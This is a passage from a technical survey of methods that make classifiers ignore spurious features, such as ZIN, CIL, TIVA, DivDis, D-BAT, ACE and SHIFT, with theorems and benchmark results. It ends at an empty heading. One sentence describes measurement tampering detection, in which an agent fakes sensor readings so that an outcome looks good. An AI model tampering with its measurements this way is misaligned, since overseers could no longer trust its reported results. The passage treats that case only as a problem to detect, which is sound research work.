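A suitable Z must meet two conditions. X_v denotes the invariant features, X_s denotes the spurious ones, and H(Y | A) is the lowest possible loss when predicting the label from A.

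- **Condition 1** requires that splitting by Z never makes the invariant features look unstable. For every function ρ, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v). This holds if Z gives no further information about the label once you know the invariant features.
- **Condition 2** requires that some split by Z exposes each spurious feature. For every single spurious feature X_s^k, there is a function ρ and a constant C > 0 with H(Y | X_s^k) − H(Y | X_s^k, ρ(Z)) ≥ C.

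Theorem 2 of Lin and colleagues shows that ZIN then selects exactly the invariant features, under three further assumptions. The classifiers must come within ε of the lowest possible loss. Adding other features to a spurious one must leave at least a fraction δ of its penalty. And every feature must lower the loss by at least γ, whatever other features the model already has. The result holds if

$$\epsilon < \frac{C\gamma\delta}{4\gamma + 2C\delta H(Y)}, \qquad \frac{H(Y)+\tfrac12\delta C}{\delta C-4\epsilon}-\frac12 \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{4\epsilon}-\frac12.$$

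The proof compares the set of invariant features with two kinds of wrong set. A set that includes a spurious feature has a penalty of at least δC, so a large enough λ makes its total worse than that of the invariant set. A set that leaves out an invariant feature loses at least γ in accuracy and can't have a lower penalty, because the invariant set's penalty is zero. λ has an upper limit because it also multiplies the errors of imperfect classifiers.

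With perfect classifiers, ε is zero and any λ above H(Y)/(δC) is enough. In the May and June example, this threshold is about 81, more than three times the value needed.

The theorem covers selecting features that are already separate columns. Lin and colleagues extend it to linear mixtures of features but have no guarantee for general neural networks. The assumption about δ fails when the invariant features determine the label completely. If nobody had flipped any labels in Coloured MNIST, shape alone would give zero loss, and adding colour would cause no penalty. Lin and colleagues expect most real labels to contain enough noise to avoid this problem, but that is less obvious for clear photographs of animals.

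### What happens when a condition fails

Both conditions are also necessary, in that ZIN can go wrong if either one fails. If Condition 1 fails, some split makes the invariant features look unstable. With a large λ, the penalty on these features can outweigh their accuracy, so that ZIN selects a different set. A small violation may do little harm if λ is moderate.

If Condition 2 fails, some spurious feature looks stable in every possible split. Adding it to the invariant features then lowers the loss without adding a penalty, so ZIN keeps it. In the example, this would happen if colour matched the label 85% of the time in both May and June, even if the rate differed between morning and evening.

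Lin and colleagues tested this with simulated data in which a spurious feature's reliability changes from north to south, say, but not from east to west. With only the north–south coordinate as Z, accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.2%, the same as with both coordinates. With only the east–west coordinate, which violates Condition 2, it was 16.8%, about as low as with ERM. It was 26.0% with the model's own inputs as Z, which violates Condition 1 because the inputs include an effect of the label.

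Two recent papers describe versions of the second problem. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) points out that an effect of the outcome, such as a downstream measurement in a biological system, can look invariant without being part of the mechanism that produces the outcome. *SplitJEPA* (2026) gives an example from robotics. If the camera angle and the lighting always change together in a fixed proportion, some combination of the two never changes, and a learner can't distinguish that combination from the invariant content. More recordings help only if they include changes in other proportions.

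### Choosing the variable

To apply the conditions, you need some idea of how Z is connected to the label. The table shows four small causal graphs, with examples.

| Graph | Example | Usable as Z? |
|---|---|---|
| Z → X_s ← Y | hospital → type of scanner ← illness | Yes |
| Z → X_v → Y | year built → floor area → price | Yes, if floor area is an input |
| Z → Y | rainfall → vegetation | No |
| Y → Z | animal → caption of the photograph | No |

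In the first graph, very ill patients are more likely to be scanned with a portable machine, especially in some hospitals. The hospital by itself gives no information about the illness, so Condition 1 holds. But once you know which scanner was used, the hospital does give information about the illness, as Condition 2 requires. In the second graph, the year is related to the price only through floor area, so it adds nothing once you know the floor area. For a variable with both kinds of link, the same reasoning applies to each path.

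A direct cause of the label fails as a variable for splitting the data into environments because it has information about the label that the other invariant features lack. An effect of the label fails for a similar reason. Suppose each Coloured MNIST image comes with a note that depends only on the label and matches it 90% of the time. Among digits whose shape indicates 1, the label is 1 in 96% of cases when the note is 1, but only 25% when the note is 0. Splitting by the note gives shape a penalty of 0.29 and colour a penalty of 0.20. Colour also has the lower loss, so it beats shape for every value of λ.

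Lin and colleagues recommend using as many auxiliary variables as possible that meet Condition 1, since each one may expose a different spurious feature. But you can't test Condition 1 directly without knowing the invariant features.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses a check that needs only the data. It takes the amount of information the environment gives about the label and subtracts the amount it gives about an ordinary model's predictions. A difference near zero suggests that any link between environment and label runs through the inputs. The difference was within 0.003 of zero on three of four datasets and −0.161 on the fourth, where the environments came from clustering the inputs.

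This check can catch an obvious direct link to the label, but it is much weaker than Condition 1. If you split Coloured MNIST by whether shape matches the label, the two classes are equally common in both parts, so the environment is independent of the label and of the predictions of a model that uses colour. The split therefore passes the check, even though it makes shape, the true cause, look completely unstable.

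### How ZIN did in tests

In the time-shift simulation discussed earlier, Z is the time of each observation. In one setting, the invariant feature matches the label in 90% of observations, while the spurious feature matches it in 99.9% of observations in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 85.36%, compared with 85.47% for IRM with the true environments, 57.31% for ERM and 16.80% for EIIL. ZIN was also within 0.7 percentage points of IRM in the other five settings.

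When the reliability of the spurious feature depended on location instead, ZIN sometimes beat IRM. In one case, the data came from four areas, but the spurious feature was 99.9% reliable in two of them and 70% reliable in the other two. ZIN merged the areas with equal reliability and reached 87.2% in the worst test environment, against 82.2% for IRM with all four areas. Recorded groups can therefore divide the data more finely than is useful.

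In this version of the CelebA task, the model must predict whether a person is smiling, and the training data link smiling to gender. Lin and colleagues used annotations such as "young", "eyeglasses" and "big nose" as Z, but not gender. Accuracy on the worst group was 47.62% with one annotation, 63.47% with four and 67.27% with all seven, compared with 47.58% for ERM and 75.03% for IRM with environments based on gender.

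One of the seven annotations is "high cheekbones". A smile raises the cheeks, so this annotation is probably an effect of the label, which the advice above was to avoid. It may also be one of the more useful annotations, because the shares of men and of women who smile differ between the groups it creates. The violation of Condition 1 could be small if the mouth in the picture already clearly shows whether someone is smiling.

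The Landcover task is to classify land cover into six types from satellite measurements over time, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. ZIN reached 66.06% with latitude and longitude as Z, and 62.50% with climate variables. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to a violation of Condition 1, because climate helps to predict land cover. Location is closely related to climate, so it presumably violates the condition too, but ZIN still did better than ERM (58.31%) with either choice of Z.

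The same experiment shows that a variable can be useful for splitting the data but harmful as an ordinary input. Adding the climate variables to ERM's inputs raised its accuracy in familiar regions from 75.9% to 76.6% but lowered it to 54.8% in Africa.

Models trained on houses built up to 1950 had to predict the prices of newer ones. Lin and colleagues used the year of construction as Z and measured each price relative to others from the same year, which removes the most direct link between Z and the label. ZIN's squared error in the worst test period was 0.48, compared with 0.67 for ERM and 0.68 for IRM with one environment per decade. Giving EIIL the year as an extra input didn't help. Giving it to HRM lowered the average error from 0.46 to 0.42 but slightly raised the worst error.

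### Why cutting time into bins can fail

IRM's poor result on house prices may be due to its environments, which were decades chosen by hand because time has no natural boundaries. Wide bins can hide a change. If colour is reliable by day but not by night, its average reliability is the same in every 24-hour bin, so it looks invariant. Narrow bins contain few examples, so their averages differ by chance.

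In *Continuous Invariance Learning*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analyse the second problem for REx, a relative of IRM that penalizes differences between the environments' average losses. With n examples split evenly across T environments, each environment has n/T examples, so the random error in its average loss has variance proportional to T/n. Summed over all environments, this variance grows in proportion to T², while the real differences between environments grow only in proportion to T. The paper proves that, under simple assumptions about how losses vary, REx prefers the spurious feature with probability at least one quarter once T exceeds some multiple of √n.

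A similar effect occurs with IRM's penalty on 50,000 Coloured MNIST images. The penalty squares each environment's average gradient, and chance alone makes that average differ from zero. In a comparison of three models, one uses only shape, one uses only colour, and one gives every image a 50% probability. The third model's gradient is exactly zero, even though the model is useless.

| Environments | Images in each | Shape beats colour if λ is above | Shape beats guessing if λ is below |
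|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 19 | 14,000 |
| 1,024 | 49 | 13 | 28 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.58 |

Almost any large λ works with two environments, but the usable range is narrow with 1,024, and no λ works with one image per environment. Experiments show the same decline. When Lin, Zhou and colleagues divided the two original environments into 1,024 smaller ones, IRM scored 50.4% and REx 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Seven other invariance methods scored between 47.2% and 58.3%.

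### Predicting the time from the label

Continuous Invariance Learning (CIL) avoids the problem by reversing the prediction. IRM asks whether time changes the prediction of the label, which requires an estimate for every moment. CIL tests whether the label helps to predict the time t, which requires an estimate only for every class, and each class has many examples. It trains one network h to predict t from the features alone, and another network g to predict it from the features and the label:

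$$\min_{w,\Phi,h}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(w(\Phi(x)),y) + \lambda\big(\|h(\Phi(x))-t\|^2 - \|g(\Phi(x),y)-t\|^2\big)\Big].$$

If the features are invariant, the label adds no information about the time, so the error in predicting time from the features is the same with or without the label. Suppose time runs from 0 to 1, and colour matches the label 80% of the time in the first half and 90% in the second. From colour alone, the best guess for the time is 0.5. If you also know the label, the best guess is 0.515 for images whose colour matches it and 0.417 for the rest, so colour is not invariant.

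Theorem 2 of Lin, Zhou and colleagues states that the penalty is zero exactly when the *average* time, given the features, is the same for every label. This is weaker than full independence. If colour is most reliable in the middle of the period and equally unreliable at both ends, the average time is 0.5 whether or not colour matches the label. CIL would then treat colour as invariant. Predicting t² as well as t would catch this case but miss others.

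CIL scored 67.2% on the version with 1,024 environments. The table compares CIL with the best result of IRM and REx, with and without bins, on other tasks. On the two simulated tasks, each method used the number of bins that worked best for it.

| Accuracy on shifted test data (%) | ERM | Best of IRM and REx | CIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated features, steady change | 25.3 | 55.4 | 61.0 |
| Simulated features, wave-like change | 36.2 | 69.9 | 76.3 |
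| Coloured MNIST, steady change | 13.5 | 49.7 | 57.2 |
| Coloured MNIST, wave-like change | 16.1 | 55.0 | 59.5 |
| House prices, by year built | 73.9 | 75.4 | 79.3 |
| Insurance fraud, by customer's age | 72.8 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Server load, by minute of the day | 57.4 | 66.5 | 71.3 |

CIL did best on every task, but its Coloured MNIST results are still far below the 75% that a model could reach using shape alone, and they varied by 7 to 9 points between runs. The gain on server load is more convincing. The server load data comes from the payment company Alipay and has 30 examples for each minute of the day. The models trained on data from outside 10:00 to 15:00, then had to predict high processor use within those hours.

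CIL needs an index that meets the same kind of conditions as Z. The customer's age is a doubtful choice of index for insurance fraud, since age could directly affect the likelihood of fraud. In that case, CIL would penalize even the right features.

### TIVA: searching the inputs for a suitable variable

If nobody has recorded a separate Z, the inputs themselves may contain one. Tan and colleagues' method, TIVA, uses this idea to split photographs by resolution in the earlier example. It uses ZIN's objective but replaces ρ(Z) with a function of u(X), the part of the input that is independent of the label.

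Lemma 1 justifies this replacement. Assume that a causal graph generates the data and that the data satisfy the Markov and faithfulness properties. Together, these mean that the independences in the data are exactly those that the graph implies. Then

$$Y \perp u(X) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; Y \perp u(X) \mid X_v,$$

where ⊥ stands for independence. The right-hand side is Condition 1. The proof is the argument given earlier: faithfulness rules out effects of the label, and the Markov property covers everything else.

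The lemma can fail without faithfulness. For example, let Y = X_v + ε, where X_v and ε are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and let A = Y − 2X_v + noise. The direct effect of Y on A exactly cancels the effect of X_v, so A is independent of Y. But if you know X_v, A gives information about ε and therefore about Y, so splitting the data by A would make the true cause look unstable.

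Cancellation is exact only when the coefficient is exactly 2, so researchers usually regard faithfulness as a mild assumption. This assumption also reconciles TIVA with the impossibility theorem. In a finite sample, however, near-cancellation can also hide a dependence. With a coefficient of 1.9 and noise of variance 1, the correlation between A and Y is only 0.04, which is easy to miss in 1,000 examples.

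Tan and colleagues find u(X) in two ways. For tables, they train a predictor with a penalty for each column it uses, then take the unused columns as u(X). This is only an approximation, because the predictor may also leave out a column that is correlated with the label but redundant. For images, they train an encoder whose output must help to reconstruct the image, and a second network to predict the label from that output. They also train the encoder to make the second network's predictions worse, which removes information about the label from the output.

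A variable needs more than independence from the label to be useful, because random noise is also independent of it. When Tan and colleagues replaced the time in the simulation with random numbers, worst-case accuracy fell to 55.0%, about the same as ERM (57.3%). Noise meets Condition 1 but not Condition 2, so TIVA has no useful split and reduces to ordinary training.

The next table gives worst-case accuracy in the six settings of the time-shift simulation. The first column shows how often the spurious feature matches the label in each half of the training period.

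| Spurious feature | Invariant feature | ZIN | TIVA, selecting columns | TIVA, learning features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% / 70% | 90% | 85.4 | 79.6 | 70.8 |
| 99.9% / 70% | 80% | 75.4 | 74.6 | 58.2 |
| 99.9% / 80% | 90% | 82.9 | 82.8 | 76.2 |
| 99.9% / 80% | 80% | 72.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| 99.9% / 90% | 90% | 75.9 | 68.5 | 54.9 |
| 99.9% / 90% | 80% | 64.7 | 34.8 | 34.3 |

TIVA nearly matches ZIN in some settings but falls far behind in the last one, where the two halves differ least and the invariant feature is noisiest. The comparison also tests learning "without domain information" less fully than the paper's title suggests, because the input columns include time here and location on Landcover, where TIVA reached 68.3% in Africa. Someone still had to record the variable, although TIVA has to find it among the input columns and ZIN receives it separately.

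CelebA is a better test, because TIVA received only the images. With learned features, its worst-group accuracy was 60.3%, between ERM (47.6%) and ZIN with seven annotations (67.3%). The spurious relation differed between the inferred environments, with smiling matching its usual gender in 65% of one and 37% of the other. Selecting features instead of learning them gave only 45.7%, probably because no single output of the image network was independent of smiling.

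### How much do the recorded variables matter in practice?

Later experiments make it hard to rank these methods. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) reran each method ten times. The table compares their results with those reported by Lin and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues.

| | CelebA, earlier accuracy (%) | CelebA, 2025 accuracy (%) | House prices, earlier error | House prices, 2025 error |
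|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 50.5 | 72.4 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| ZIN | 67.3 | 60.3 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| TIVA | 60.3 | 72.8 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| IRM | 75.0 | 74.1 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

(All figures are for the worst group or test period.)

ZIN went from best to worst of the three label-free methods on CelebA, and TIVA did the same on house prices. This is partly because Wang, Lai and Zhong gave all three methods the seven CelebA annotations, whereas TIVA had originally worked from images alone. EIIL's 22-point difference is harder to explain and suggests that training details matter as much as the method. Only IRM, which was given the environments, scored about the same both times.

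The paper's own method uses Z as ZIN does but changes the penalty. It learns the penalty's weight λ during training, so λ can grow while the penalty is still positive. One version also replaces the square of the gradient with its absolute value. The two versions had worst-group accuracies of 69.0% and 61.8% on CelebA, and worst errors of 0.40 and 0.37 on house prices. The changes helped, but on CelebA the better version still did worse than EIIL and TIVA.

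A direct way to test whether Z matters is to shuffle its values. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this with a method that infers environments from Z and gives extra weight to difficult examples within each one. In house-price prediction, shuffling the years of construction raised the average error from 0.41 to 0.51, so the years had contributed information.

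On the Adult census data, scrambling the auxiliary variables made almost no difference. Even before the scrambling, the inferred environments barely matched the true groups of race and sex, with an overlap of 0.007 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy was also similar whether Wang, Zhong and colleagues supplied the true groups, shuffled groups or no real division. A good score on this version of Adult therefore isn't evidence that a method has found useful environments.

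## What if the true cue and the spurious one never disagree in training?

If the two cues never disagree in training, every method covered so far fails, even with true environment or group labels. Suppose every training digit from 0 to 4 in Coloured MNIST were green and every digit from 5 to 9 were red. A model that used colour would misclassify the same images as a model that used shape, namely those with flipped labels, so we could not tell from a model's mistakes which feature it had learned.

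Splitting the data wouldn't help either. Colour and shape have the same value c in every image, so for any environment e,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{colour}=c,\, e] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{shape}=c,\, e].$$

The two features look equally stable in every possible partition, including the true one. Dates and locations only supply more partitions.

Real datasets can come close to this *complete correlation*. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many of these X-rays show the thin drain that doctors insert as treatment. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, but this doesn't help diagnose patients who haven't been treated yet.

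The DivDis paper studies this problem by removing all minority examples from the training data of several benchmarks. For Waterbirds, this removed just 240 of the 4,795 images. The table gives worst-group accuracies, with DivDis in the last row. The CelebA task here is to tell whether a person's mouth is slightly open, with lipstick as the spurious feature.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
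|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| ERM | 7.0 | 57.0 | 22.8 |
| JTT | 26.5 | 51.2 | 40.5 |
| GroupDRO | 47.1 | 59.3 | 39.8 |
| DivDis | 82.4 | 85.6 | 71.5 |

When the two cues always agree in training, JTT and GroupDRO have no minority examples to upweight. Their comparison with DivDis is uneven, because DivDis also gets unlabelled data containing the combinations of cues that are missing from the training set.

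### Training models to disagree

DivDis learns several predictors instead of one and postpones the choice between them. Suppose all the cows in the training data stand on grass and all the camels on sand. "Classify by animal" and "classify by background" both fit perfectly, but they differ on a cow in the desert, so unlabelled data that includes such pictures can separate them.

The method uses one network with several output heads f₁, …, f_N, and minimizes

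$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of each head on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the *unlabelled* data, which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. The third keeps each head's mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix p(y), so that a head can't minimise the second term by assigning every unlabelled example to one class. Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximal disagreement because two heads that always give opposite answers may be using the same feature.

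Someone then has to choose a head by labelling the few examples on which the heads disagree most, labelling a random sample, or looking at heatmaps of the image regions that each head uses. If one of two heads is 50 points more accurate than the other, Lee and colleagues' bound implies that 36 random labels are enough to pick the better one with 95% probability. In a test with handwritten digits stacked on photographs of cars and trucks, 32 random labels were enough, or one label on an example where the heads disagreed.

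With four labels, DivDis did better on Waterbirds and CelebA than two methods that used 128 labels to retrain an ordinary model. The disagreement term was essential. When Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently and picked the better one in the same way, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 36.0%.

This approach deals with the impossibility theorem more directly than inferring environments does. EIIL and XRM fail when colour is the true cause, but DivDis can learn one head for colour and one for shape, then use the labels to choose between them.

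Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains a first model h₁ in the ordinary way, then a second model h₂ that must fit the labelled data and contradict h₁ on the unlabelled data. For each unlabelled example, the penalty is

$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two models disagree. In a simple case with two binary features, Pagliardini and colleagues prove that if h₁ uses only colour, h₂ will use only shape, provided that the unlabelled data contain the combinations missing from training.

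On a version of Coloured MNIST in which each digit always had its own colour, ERM reached 12.3% accuracy and D-BAT reached 90.2%. On digits stacked on cars and trucks, ERM reached 50.0% and D-BAT reached 73.3%.

### How often the features must disagree

Both penalties contain a hidden assumption about the unlabelled data. Take the pair of models you would like to find, one that uses shape and one that uses colour, each 99% confident in its predictions. With balanced classes, this pair gets the following penalties. (Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

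| Share of unlabelled data where shape and colour disagree | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, assuming at least 10% | ACE, assuming at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

DivDis favours the right pair of models when the features disagree half the time, and D-BAT does so when they always disagree. When the features disagree 10% of the time, both methods can lower the penalty by making one model wrong about ordinary examples.

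Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, confirmed this with the published code of both methods. On the digits-and-vehicles task, each method did best at its own ideal share of unlabelled examples in which the cues disagree, and accuracy was up to 30 points lower at other shares. As the share approached zero, both methods fell to chance, because the cues then almost never disagreed in the unlabelled data either.

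ACE, in the last two columns, drops the assumption of a particular share. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, ask for disagreement only on the examples where the heads already disagree most. For two heads, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in T_{01}}\big[\ell(f_1(x),0)+\ell(f_2(x),1)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in T_{10}}\big[\ell(f_1(x),1)+\ell(f_2(x),0)\big].$$

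T₀₁ contains the k unlabelled examples that the first head comes closest to classifying as 0 while the second classifies them as 1, and T₁₀ contains the k examples closest to the reverse. The user sets k through a lower bound on the *mix rate*, the share of new data where the features disagree. With 1,000 examples and a bound of 10%, k is 50, so the two sets hold 100 examples in total. Training makes the heads more confident in these opposing labels and does not push them to disagree on the other 900 examples. Small initial differences between the heads therefore grow until each head uses a different feature.

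Daniels and colleagues prove that the right pair gets the lowest possible penalty whenever the bound doesn't exceed the true mix rate. Other pairs may get the same penalty, so minimizing it isn't guaranteed to find the right one. They also compared the methods on six image and text datasets with complete correlation, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%, but got worse as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, ACE did best at rates of 50% and above, and poorly at lower rates.

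So the bound has to be valid and fairly tight, but without labels you don't know the true rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the bound until the loss on held-out data starts to climb. This worked well on synthetic images and moderately well on real ones, but they chose the cut-off knowing the true rates and test results.

They also tried ACE on *measurement tampering detection*, where complete correlation arises naturally. A model has to tell whether an outcome is really good or whether an agent has faked the sensor readings. The trusted training data contain no faked readings, so the sensors always match the real outcome. In the new data, about 10% of cases are fakes. ACE came within one point of the best existing method on one of two datasets and beat DivDis on both. The best existing method also used the sensor readings from the new data, which ACE didn't need.

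### What disagreement can miss

Models can disagree with each other without any of them doing better than guessing. Suppose the correct label for each of four unlabelled images is 0. There are seven ways to get two or four of the labels wrong. Any two of these seven sets of predictions differ on at least half the images, so they count as diverse, but none is right on more than half. Benoit and colleagues prove more generally that for n unlabelled examples, there can be 2n − 1 diverse predictors that are all no better than guessing.

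In practice, the methods find useful predictors because neural networks are biased towards some features over others, so the results depend heavily on the choice of network. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of only 49.4% with their second-best pretrained network, and that going from two heads to five didn't help. They also built two sets of unlabelled images for the same training data. With the first set, D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using a ResNet (a standard image network). With the second, it reached 55.4% using the simple network and 77.0% using the ResNet.

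Features that are hard to learn are the most likely to be missed. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on collages of four small images, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. With four heads, the best head's accuracy was 99.4% for the handwritten digit but only 53.4% for the photograph. Guessing gives 50%, and a model trained to use the photograph reached 68.7%. If the photograph had been the invariant feature, there would have been no good head to select, however many examples were labelled.

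DivDis can also do worse than ordinary training. When the CelebA task was to recognize wavy hair and the spurious feature was high cheekbones, it scored 67.1% on the worst group, against 71.9% for ERM and 83.7% for GroupDRO.

The unlabelled data can also introduce a new shortcut. If they look different from the training data, the second model can learn to agree with the first on images that resemble the training data and disagree on the rest. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this problem. This shortcut may explain why D-BAT reached only 58.0% on cars and trucks when the unlabelled pictures showed other objects, such as frogs and cats. The same substitution did no harm on Coloured MNIST, where D-BAT still reached 90.1% with unlabelled digits from other classes.

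Finding suitable unlabelled data may be the hardest part. In the X-ray experiment, Lee and colleagues sampled the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which required knowing about the drains. Even then, the AUC on patients without drains rose only from 0.717 to 0.737. The AUC is the probability that a random ill patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* proposes generating the missing combinations of features instead, and reports that image generators trained on correlated data can produce new combinations at certain stages of training.

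### Removing features by hand

If no data separate the features, a person may still be able to tell them apart inside the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, propose a method called SHIFT for language models. It relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activations x as a sum of a few active components:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

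Each direction vᵢ is an internal feature, which people can often interpret, fᵢ is its strength on this input, b is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each internal feature were zero, and keep those with a large effect.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features, using the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.
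3. Set the features that the person judges irrelevant to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data without them.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on telling professors from nurses using short professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 internal features with a large effect on the classifier to be irrelevant to the task, such as ones that promote words associated with women. The table gives accuracy on test data with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

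| Accuracy (%) | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Removing 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data (oracle) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier mostly predicted gender. After SHIFT with retraining, its output matched gender barely more often than chance, and its accuracy on profession was equal to the oracle's. Retraining used the same one-sided biographies, but the classifier could no longer rely on the gender features that Marks and colleagues had removed.

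This is an impressive result for a method that had no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The missing information came from people who knew that gender isn't part of the job. They would probably choose wrongly on MCOLOR, where colour is the true cause. The test also wasn't blind, since the researchers who judged the features had built the dataset around gender.

SHIFT also works only if the model already represents the right feature. A language model pretrained on general text represents professions, but a network trained from scratch on completely correlated data may not learn the harder feature at all. Pagliardini and colleagues trained such a network on pairs of digits, searched it for an unbiased part, and found none that did better than guessing.

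The autoencoder can also miss features. In Marks and colleagues' experiments, the remainder ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the analysis of the biography classifier with more specialized autoencoders and still found remainders that affected the classifier's output. A person can't inspect a spurious feature in the remainder, so SHIFT would leave it in place.

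## How different must the environments be?

Invariance training works only if every spurious feature's relation to the label changes between environments, and small changes take far more data to detect than large ones. If two cues always agree, no way of partitioning the data will produce such a change. For less extreme cases, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out how much change is enough, assuming a linear model with Gaussian noise and known environments.

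### Measuring the difference

Zhou and colleagues define a *separation parameter* γ. Take all examples with the same invariant features x, and compute the average of each spurious feature j in each environment. The gap Δⱼ(x) is the highest of these averages minus the lowest. The separation is the typical size of the largest gap:

$$\Delta_j(x) = \max_e \mathbb{E}_e[X_{s,j}\mid X_v=x] - \min_e \mathbb{E}_e[X_{s,j}\mid X_v=x], \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j \Delta_j(X_v)^2\big]}.$$

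In the main model, each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, and only the multiple differs between environments. If a feature is 0.9Y plus noise in one environment and 0.5Y plus noise in the other, the separation γ is 0.4. The definition also works for Coloured MNIST if you code shape, colour and label as +1 or −1. The original environments, where colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time, have a separation of 0.1. With rates of 10% and 90%, it would be 0.8.

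If the multiples are the same in every environment, γ is zero and all environments have the same distribution. Every set of features then passes the invariance test. The environment labels add no information to the pooled data, and the pooled data alone can't identify the invariant features, even if there is an unlimited amount of it.

### Every spurious direction has to shift

A large γ isn't enough, because it reflects only the feature that shifts most. For example, HRM's two folders of cat and dog photographs expose the signature but not the background.

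Combinations of features can also avoid the invariance penalty, as in the earlier example of camera angle and lighting. Suppose feature A is 0.9Y plus noise in the first environment and 0.5Y plus noise in the second, while feature B is 0.7Y plus noise in the first and 0.3Y plus noise in the second. Both coefficients on Y fall by 0.4, but A − B is 0.2Y plus noise in both environments, so a model can use it to improve its predictions without being penalized.

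If k of the d features are invariant, there are d − k spurious directions to expose. The differences between |E| environments cover at most |E| − 1 directions, so covering every spurious direction takes at least d − k + 1 environments, or 17 for 16 spurious features. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer can be enough if the spurious features have more structure. For example, a direction that never shifts does no harm if it carries no information about the label, since using it would not make a model more accurate.

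To find every direct cause of the label, you also need environments that shift each cause. Such shifts rule out the incomplete sets of causes described in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*. This requirement matters less for prediction, because training also optimises for accuracy, which favours including a missing cause.

### How separation affects the amount of data

Let n be the number of examples per environment. If γ stays above some fixed positive value, the best possible method has an expected squared error proportional to

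$$\frac{k(d-k)}{n\,|\mathcal{E}|}.$$

The error is the distance between the estimated and true spaces of invariant features, and k(d − k) is the number of parameters needed to specify such a space. The result assumes that the invariance violation grows steadily with distance from the true space, which the paper doesn't prove in general.

To show the effect of γ, Zhou and colleagues assume that every spurious direction shifts by an amount comparable to γ. There is then a critical sample size per environment,

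$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}.$$

No method can guarantee an error below a certain constant with fewer than half this number of examples. With more than twice this number, the best method's squared error is proportional to k(d − k)/(n|E|γ²).

The table applies the formula to four invariant features and one spurious feature. The theory doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so the table uses an arbitrary value of 100, and only the ratios between its numbers matter.

 

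| Environments | Separation γ | Critical examples per environment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 313 | 625 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Halving the separation γ between environments quadruples the data needed. Two very different environments (γ = 0.8) therefore require a sixteenth as much data as ten similar ones (γ = 0.2). This comparison holds only with one spurious feature. With two, A and B, a pair of environments may fail to reveal that a combination like A − B is spurious, however large γ is.

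Simulations with 20 features, four of them invariant, show the same pattern. At a separation of 0.1, the method found 20% of the invariant features, the share expected from choosing four features at random. At 0.6 it found all of them. In a separate test, raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased the share of invariant features found from 70% to 100%.

### Enough data, but too much computation

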